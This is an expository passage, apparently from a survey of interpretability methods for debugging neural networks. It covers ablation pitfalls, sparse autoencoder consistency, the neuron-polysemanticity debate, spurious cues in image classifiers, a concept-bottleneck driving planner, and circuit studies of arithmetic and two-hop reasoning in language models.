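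In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion also rules out explanations that everyone would accept, and that the cases in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to control a model, since the patched direction does change the answer. But someone diagnosing a fault needs to know what the network was using before anyone intervened, and the effect of the patch alone isn't enough to establish that.

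Ablation can also mislead in the opposite way, by making an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter language model as it recalled facts. For each attention layer, they compared how much the layer directly added to the right answer's logit with how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. The two numbers would match if the other layers' contributions stayed the same, but the fall was often much smaller because a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the most likely answer, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these changes offset about 70% of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout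 alone can't explain the compensation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Part of it comes from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream. Removing one component makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Researchers can account for self-repair by measuring a component's direct contribution as well as the effect of removing it, or by ablating suspected backup components along with it.

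More than one explanation may fit, even when every measurement is sound. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced it perfectly, and each circuit had on average more than 500 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also started with candidate algorithms and found that several matched the same network's activations. Testing new inputs can't show which explanation is right, because XOR has only four possible inputs and all the circuits agree on them.

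Larger models probably have this problem too, though no one can list all their circuits to count the alternatives. A later paper by Méloux and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They repeated a popular circuit search with resampled data, reworded prompts and different settings, and the circuits varied considerably. They recommend reporting this variation alongside the circuit, which is the more practical remedy. A head that appears in nearly every repetition is a much safer target for a repair than one that appears in a few.

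Sparse autoencoders vary in a similar way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and then paired up the most similar latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of latents had a counterpart under another seed. An older type of autoencoder was more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

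Song and colleagues (2025) replied in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that the right design choices make dictionaries much more consistent. They reported an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries trained on a language model. This average can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of latents above a similarity threshold. Someone who blames a fault on one latent can train a second dictionary and check whether a similar latent appears and has the same effect.

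### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until recently, researchers usually tested each new method on tasks they chose themselves, so it was hard to tell whether the methods were improving. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* to compare methods on the same four tasks and five models. The tasks include the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

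One half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the model's components or the connections between them, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones and ablates the rest. If $m$ is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, the score at a given size is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{all ablated})}$$

Suppose the whole model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.5. Then $f=(2.5-0.5)/(3.0-0.5)=0.8$. The benchmark repeats this for circuits ranging from a tiny fraction of the model to all of it, so a method can't do well by picking one favourable size. It combines the results into two scores, one that rewards high performance and one that rewards staying close to $f=1$. These scores can conflict because a circuit sometimes outperforms the full model, for example by leaving out heads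 that work against the right answer. Such a circuit is useful for finding components that help performance, but it describes what the full model does poorly.

The benchmark's other half tests methods for finding an intermediate quantity inside an activation. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a model might first compute the position of the right answer and then produce its letter. The benchmark takes the features that supposedly encode the position in the model's run on one prompt and copies them into its run on another, then checks whether the model gives the answer that the new position implies.

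Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best at finding circuits. The strongest attribution methods used integrated gradients. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to train one or more directions for a quantity, did best at finding intermediate quantities. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw coordinates of the activation. However, distributed alignment search belongs to the family of methods that Makelov and colleagues criticised, and a direction can score well on the benchmark by controlling the answer, even if the network doesn't normally use it.

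A 2025 shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop opened the benchmark to outside teams. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits and improved on the earlier results, partly by combining several methods' rankings. One team entered the benchmark's other half and did better than the earlier methods by using low-dimensional and nonlinear projections. The benchmark's tasks have short answers that are clearly right or wrong, so a high score doesn't show that a method can find the cause of a long, harmful reply.

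### How the parts get their names

A circuit of latents or neurons explains little until someone describes what each part represents. A dictionary may have hundreds of thousands of latents, so researchers use language models to label them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. One model, the explainer, receives pieces of text that activate a latent and writes a description of what they have in common. Another, the scorer, uses this description to try to tell texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. In an older form of scoring, the scorer estimates the activation on every token, and the score depends on how well the estimates match the real values.

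Both the description and its score come from language models, and there is no known correct label to check them against. Kim and colleagues distinguish faults in the latent from faults in the label. A latent may fire on texts with nothing in common, or two latents may divide a concept arbitrarily, for example when each responds to only some mathematical terms. Either of those two would look fine if examined alone. A label may describe the topic but miss a shared spelling pattern, or describe the words but miss the tone or setting. A low score could come from any of these faults. Their software compares labels from three explainers using three kinds of score and sends doubtful cases to a person. This helps, although three language models can share the same bias.

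Most labels also describe only what activates a part of the network, but a researcher looking for the cause of an answer needs to know how that part affects the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention "John", so someone searching the labels to find out why the model wrote the name would miss this neuron.

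### Whether neurons have one meaning

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability research and tools, and he had helped establish the view he now rejects. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

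Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the front end of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. The V-shape explanation fits these responses better than the explanation that the neuron merely combines cats and cars. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

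Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains related meanings as it develops. One neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a neuron would instead combine unrelated things because they rarely occur at the same time. Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is evidence against superposition in that network if others who examine the neurons agree with his descriptions.

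For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B by Cammarata. A neuron can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he led at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, points out that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier project used an older model, GPT-2 XL, and weaker tools. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata has since re-examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning in about 70% of them. Much of the improvement therefore comes from how researchers examine neurons and what they count as a single meaning.

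In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the work interesting but says that it defines a single meaning too loosely, that several of the examples still look polysemantic, and that it doesn't significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on where one draws the line, especially for weak activations, but thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. However, if a chain as long as the one from "iy" to "do it yourself" counts as one job, it's hard to say what would count as two. The 90% figure is informative only if the same judges would rarely find a single job in a neuron made by deliberately mixing two unrelated neurons.

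Nanda also objects, according to the Hindustan Times, that even a correct label may not fully describe a neuron, because the neuron may have a different role in combination with others. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with one for socks. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a model is safe, but less so for someone diagnosing a fault that has already appeared, who can ablate the combination and see whether the fault goes away.

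In November, Goodfire researchers published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its blocks of neurons. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge given only a neuron's description could tell passages where it fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because even a vague description such as "about ships" would rule out most random passages. Tigges and colleagues also ablated neurons and replaced their strong activations with values estimated from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. This is better evidence because it tests whether the description captures what the rest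 of the model uses from the neuron. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activations have a few describable functions.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a new pseudonymous account called inneratom-ai, was the first detailed challenge to the sparsity result. The account's work has not had outside review. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Goodfire tested also has a block that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left intact. Including it raised the share of neurons kept under their rule from about 8% to about 18%. These results suggest that a full account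 of how a large model processes even one token would involve a great many neurons. They don't test whether each neuron has one meaning, which inneratom-ai has promised to study separately.

Shone and Dunlap, in a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, tested a narrower claim than Cammarata's by looking at what neurons add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could pass this test and still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Features could also overlap in the residual stream even if each neuron is easy to describe. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways a neuron can have several meanings without superposition, including when features lie at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons.

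Neurons are practical for debugging because they are already part of the model, so they don't change with the random seed of a second network trained to interpret it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen without any labelled examples steered models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

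## Image classifiers and driving systems that rely on the wrong cue

A classifier can score well by using a spurious cue, which predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to that answer. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same cue, so a high test score doesn't rule this out. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a horse classifier that partly relied on a copyright tag. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language.

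Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that classifies an image from statistics about its small patches. The two recognised horses about equally well. To see which parts of an image each classifier relied on, the researchers made heat maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the score for a class.

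Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the class score and divides it up backwards through the layers. If a unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each unit $i$ that feeds into it gets a share in proportion to its contribution, which is its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ij}$:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

For example, if a unit with relevance 2 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. The relevance of all the pixels adds up to the class score, apart from small corrections.

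The neural network's maps highlighted horses and riders, but many of the older classifier's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. These edits are better evidence than the maps because they show that the tag changed the classification.

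Someone who checks only a few heat maps could easily miss such a tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts all the maps for a class into groups. It shrinks the maps to a common size and links each one to the maps most similar to it. In the simplest case, if $W$ is the matrix of links and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the number of links each map has, then $L=D-W$ has one zero eigenvalue for every group of maps with no links to the rest. Real groups overlap a little, so the researcher counts the small eigenvalues before a jump and uses that count as the number of groups. A person then needs to look at only a few maps from each group.

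For horses, the analysis found four groups of maps. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The remaining two highlighted the tag, one in portrait images and one in landscape images. This split suggests that the method groups maps mainly by where the relevance falls, so it would probably not gather a cue that changes position between images into one group.

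The analysis also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps by eye. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers' software padded the edges of photographs that weren't square. In pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

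### Heat maps that don't depend on the network

A heat map can help with debugging only if it depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps do. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, which erased what it had learned. After each step, they made new maps and compared them with the originals by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

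They also trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise their training images, reaching more than 95% accuracy on them but doing no better than chance on new ones. A good explanation should look different for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights the maps in a late layer by their effect on the class score, passed these tests. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from both failed methods barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the upper layers, although the network could no longer classify anything. They still outlined the object clearly and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

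Another group of methods multiplies each pixel's value $x_i$ by a gradient $g_i$. If a pixel is black, $x_i=0$, so the product is zero whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, the map therefore shows the shape of the digit even when the network's weights are random. This can persuade someone that the network relies on the right cue, and Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye.

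*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) extended the criticism to several versions of relevance propagation, the method used in the horse case. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They pointed out that strongly active units in the lower layers tend to contribute strongly even after the test randomizes the layers above, so a faithful map should keep some of its shape. They also found that uninformative maps can easily do well on the test. The test seems best used to catch bad methods, since passing it is only weak evidence that a map is right. The horse result doesn't depend on this dispute, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the images.

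### Cues nobody suspects

The tag was a visible object in the images that Lapuschkin and colleagues were already examining, but other cues may be less obvious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial cues, including a tag, a stripe and a blurred background, to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. They paired a cue with one class during training to produce models that they knew relied on it, and they trained normal models for comparison.

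When investigators know about the cue, they can give the faulty model images that contain it and check whether the explanation picks it out. If they don't suspect the cue, they may have only ordinary images, and the explanations can raise suspicion only if they look different from those of a normal model. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations in both situations, and also checked for false alarms, in which an explanation highlights the cue even though the model doesn't use it.

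The methods were ineffective when the investigator didn't know the cue in advance, especially when the cue was a blurred background, which has no distinct spot for a map to highlight. Heat maps also gave false alarms. Investigators therefore can't conclude that a model uses a tag because the map highlights it, or that a model is sound because the map shows nothing odd. Adebayo and colleagues built the faults themselves, so they knew the right answer in every case, which is rarely possible with a real model. But their artificial cues may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

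They also tested methods that rank training examples by their influence on a prediction, and methods based on concepts. A heat map shows which parts of an image are relevant to the prediction, but not what the network responds to there. If the map highlights the bottom left corner, the network may be responding to letters, a particular word or strong contrast. A concept method can distinguish between these possibilities.

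The concept method they tested comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018). A researcher first collects examples of a concept, such as stripes, along with some random images, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. This gives a direction $v_C$ for the concept. If $h_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ as a function of the activation $a(x)$, the method reports the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which a small push towards the concept would raise the score:

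$$\text{score}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : \nabla h_k(a(x))\cdot v_C>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

If the score for zebras was positive on 80 of 100 zebra images, the result would be 0.8. The researcher also has to compare this with the results for random directions, some of which will be high by chance. Like steering, the calculation shows only how the concept could affect the score. The researcher also has to choose the concept beforehand. To measure a model's sensitivity to blur, for example, they must first think of blur and collect blurred images.

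### A car that decides through concepts

Engineers can also make concepts part of how a network makes decisions. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) described it in a preprint, and the final paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

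The car's planner is a neural network that summarises the surroundings and then scores possible trajectories. CW-Net goes between the summary and the scoring. If $z$ is the summary and $r$ the scores, the original planner computes $r=f(z)$, while the wrapped planner computes

$$c=g(z), \qquad r=\tilde f(c)$$

where each entry of $c$ is a value for a concept such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The final stage chooses a trajectory from these values, and a display shows them to the driver at the same time. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes with labelled concepts and designed it to imitate the original planner's decisions.

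This arrangement is a form of concept bottleneck. *What's in the Bottle*, a survey of such models, separates the choice of concepts from the way a model detects them, and CW-Net could go wrong at either point. If the planner responds to wet roads but the list has no concept for them, the display can't show this. The model can also give a listed concept the wrong value. Even a concept's name may not cover everything its value encodes, because the values are probabilities and can carry extra information. A driver would read both 0.31 and 0.34 as meaning there is probably no cyclist, but the final stage may treat them differently.

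Motional tested CW-Net on a real car with a safety driver. The planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps, which made it good for studying faults. In one test the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

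Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, says that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data. Removing the cone rules out the driver's explanation but doesn't establish Tomov's. The planner's design gives his explanation some support, since whatever made it choose to stop had to act through the concept values. A more direct test would be to hold the stopped-vehicle value low and see whether the planner still chose to stop. The claim about training data needs separate evidence, such as results from retraining the planner without the suspected scenes.

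The car also stopped repeatedly near a passenger pick-up zone. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* reports that the display showed a raised value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car to a different position relative to the parked vehicles, the value fell and the car drove on. According to the preprint, however, this test used a version of CW-Net in which the concepts ran alongside the planner and didn't affect its decision. The display was therefore only a probe, which can pick up information that the planner doesn't use. Moving the car also changed the rest of the scene, not just its distance from the parked vehicles. The explanation led to a successful prediction, which is useful to a driver, but the evidence that closeness caused the stop is weaker than it would be in the main version.

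The cyclist case was more serious because the car seemed to behave correctly. It stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, so the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner was choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency braking system was stopping the car. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't configured to receive information about cyclists.

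A value that is always low could mean that the planner has no information about cyclists, or just that the detector is poor. As The Rundown notes, the validation results in the *Nature* paper's supplement show that CW-Net made errors in classifying concepts. Here the missing input can account for both the low value and the dangerous trajectories, but the researchers had to examine the planner and the braking system to find that out. The display gave them a reason to investigate even though the car was stopping safely.

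### Whether the explanations helped people

Three cases of a driver's mistake are too few to show whether CW-Net helps people in general, so the researchers also ran online studies of how well people could predict the car's behaviour. The Rundown reports that one study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another involved 99 people, not counting those excluded for failing attention checks. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering, which is a fair comparison because any additional information might help people predict better. Participants with the concept explanations predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events. According to Centrum.cz, the benefit was greatest where the car's behaviour went against people's first intuition.

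The results are weaker evidence about safety on the road, and nobody has yet shown that CW-Net's display reduces crashes. In the larger study, participants watched recordings online of a car that a person was driving on public roads in Las Vegas, and they didn't have to take control. According to The Rundown, the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner, and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A driver has little time when a car is heading for a cyclist, so the display may be more useful to an engineer reviewing the trip afterwards.

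### Explaining a network without changing it

The car drives with the wrapped version of the planner, and CW-Net's concepts explain that version's decisions. They explain the original planner's decisions only where the two planners make the same decision for the same reason. MIT News says that CW-Net explains the car's decisions without altering the original model, which is true in the sense that the original network remains available.

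Tomov reports a difference in driving performance of less than 1% on benchmarks. That is good evidence that the concept layer doesn't make the car drive much worse, but an average can hide disagreements in rare situations, which are often the ones an engineer wants to explain. The parentheses networks had nearly identical scores on ordinary strings and still followed different rules. Similarly, a wrapped planner trained to imitate the original might stop at a cone because of an imagined vehicle, while the original stops for some other reason.

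An engineer whose unmodified network misbehaves could first run it and the wrapped version on a recording of the fault. If only the original stops, the wrapped version can't be used to explain why. If both stop, the wrapped version's concepts suggest a hypothesis, which the engineer still needs to test in the original. Lindsey and colleagues faced the same problem when they traced the Dallas circuit in a substitute for Claude, and dealt with it by intervening in Claude itself. The engineer could edit the recorded scene, or patch the direction for "stopped vehicle" in the original network's activations, and see whether the planner's choice changes.

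Engineers can also attach a concept detector to the original network without letting the detector affect the decision, as in the parked-vehicle test. This leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but no longer guarantees that the decision passed through the concepts. Engineers who can still change the planner are better off with the main version of CW-Net, which lets them override a single concept and measure how the chosen trajectory changes.

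## How language models reach answers, and why some answers are wrong

CW-Net's designers decided in advance which concepts the car's planner had to use. Nobody does this for a language model, so researchers have to find its intermediate steps after training. Lindsey and colleagues looked for these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing attribution graphs for short prompts and then intervening in the model. Other researchers have studied some of the same tasks in open models with different methods. Where the two sets of results agree, the mechanism probably isn't unique to Claude.

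### Arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 using two main pathways that run at the same time, rather than adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens as people learn to do at school. In one pathway, which is approximate, latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 drive a latent for sums near 92. The other pathway deals only with the last digit. Latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 drive a latent that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and this drives a latent for sums ending in 5. Together, the pathways give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

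Anthropic's researchers tested the pathways by suppressing the latents for the final 6. The last-digit pathway weakened, the approximate one stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. This looks like the last digit of 9 + 9 attached to the correct tens digit. But when they suppressed the latents for the final 9, the model answered 91, whereas the same pattern would give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiment is good evidence that the pathways are separate, but it doesn't fully explain these wrong answers.

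The model also uses the addition-table latent in text that contains no sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, it has to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 (the year before the journal's founding) plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latent for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A fault in this latent could therefore cause errors in dates and tables as well as in arithmetic questions.

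Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had added the numbers. It described the school method, including the carried 1, although the graph for its answer contained the same pathways as before. A model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training data but learns to add through a separate process, so asking it to explain a wrong sum is a poor way to find the cause of the error.

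In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found similar partial rules in the neurons of four open models. They used activation patching to find the circuit for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

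Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. If neuron $n$ has activation $h_n$ and writes the vector $v_n$, and $u_r$ is the direction that raises the logit of the number $r$, the neurons together push towards $r$ by roughly

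$$\text{push}(r)=\sum_n h_n\,(v_n\cdot u_r)$$

Each neuron adds only a little to the logit of 158, but enough of them raise it to make 158 the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are unrelated and their order doesn't matter.

They tested the account by ablating all the neurons for one rule at a time. On sums where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other sums. The remaining accuracy makes sense if each sum relies on several rules. When they ablated neurons from several of the rules that matched a given sum, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia 6.9B, another of the models, ablating 25 such neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

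The rules don't combine into a procedure that always works, so the right number sometimes gets too little support. This explains in general why the model gets some sums wrong, but it is much less useful for predicting which ones. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons matched the failed sums than the successful ones, although the researchers had suspected that too few did. The total push towards the right answer was only slightly lower for the failed sums.

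Nikankin and colleagues conclude that weak support for the right answer is the main cause of failure. But they measured only the push towards the right number, and a model answers wrongly when some other number gets a higher logit. Subtracting the push towards the highest-scoring wrong number might predict failures better. A more direct test would be to strengthen the matching neurons on sums the model got wrong and count how many answers become correct.

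The two studies examined different models and different units, so their agreement is good evidence that language models can add by combining partial rules. But Claude's rules look more organised than the word "bag" suggests. Its last-digit pathway has a definite order and gives an exact result, much like one step of the school method. Nikankin and colleagues say that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently from Llama 3 8B, which reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token.

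### Two-step questions

In the Dallas example, Claude first identified Texas and then found its capital. Lindsey and colleagues could disrupt the two parts of the task separately. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly changed the latents for naming a capital. Suppressing the latents for the word "capital" weakened the latents for naming a capital but hardly changed the Texas latents.

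They found a similar intermediate step when the model answered a medical question. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". The graph for this answer contained latents for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed these latents, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. Latents for such problems had also been active in the original run.

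A sensible answer doesn't always have such a clear mechanism behind it. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. But the latents for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

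A model can also get a two-step question wrong when it can answer each step correctly on its own. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied such failures in six open models, using questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They kept only failures where the model answered both steps correctly when asked separately, in this case naming John Lennon as the performer and Yoko Ono as his spouse, so missing knowledge can't easily explain the errors. They also tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as giving "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of Imagine is".

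To find the layer at which a model identifies Lennon, the researchers copied a layer's activation at the word "Imagine" into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the activation represents. If the description named Lennon, they counted him as identified at that layer. This method found the intermediate answer, such as Lennon, for 41% to 78% of questions, depending on the model and whether it had answered correctly. When the method found the intermediate answer, it was usually in the early layers. Attention then carried information to the last token in the middle layers, and the final answer appeared at that token in later layers.

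This order creates a problem because an activation passes through each layer only once. If a model identifies Lennon late, it may already be past the layers that could retrieve his spouse. Information may also move from "Imagine" to the last token before the model has identified Lennon. In Llama 3 8B, Lennon or his equivalent first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and 11.9 when it was wrong. Information began to reach the last token at layer 10.2 for right answers and 7.5 for wrong ones.

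The pattern is less clear across all six models. The table lists the average layers that Biran and colleagues found, first for right answers and then for wrong ones. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that they could correct by intervening at the end of the first step (the word "Imagine" in the example) and at the last token.

| Model | Intermediate fact first appears (right / wrong) | Information reaches last token (right / wrong) | Wrong answers corrected ("Imagine" / last token) |
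|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 41% / 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 32% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 39% / 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 63% / 62% |

In failures, the intermediate fact appeared later in only four of the six models, and the difference in Llama 2 7B was just 0.2 layers. Information moved earlier in failures in five of the six, but one of the tests for this movement was looser for wrong answers, which could make the movement seem earlier than it was. Biran and colleagues blocked attention between the two tokens and checked whether right answers became incorrect, but for wrong answers they counted any change in the text.

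Back-patching, the intervention in the last column, gives better evidence. Biran and colleagues ran the question once and saved the activation at one token from a later layer. They then ran the question again with that activation inserted at the same token in an earlier layer, so the model could process the later result through layers it had already used. No information came from another prompt, so a correct answer had to come from what the model already had.

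This corrected between 32% and 66% of failures, depending on the model and the token. However, Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some corrections may be luck. The right pair also varies between questions, and nobody would know which to use without already having the answer. The figures therefore show how many failures might be correctable, and any fixed choice of layers would probably correct fewer.

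The results support the idea that many failures come from running out of suitable layers, but they are less clear about where the problem occurs. In the Llama models, back-patching at the last token worked slightly more often than at the end of the first step, so the fault may often lie in the second step. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions and that getting the model to write out its reasoning would be far more effective. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of its input, and it can use all its layers to find his spouse.

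### Invented facts

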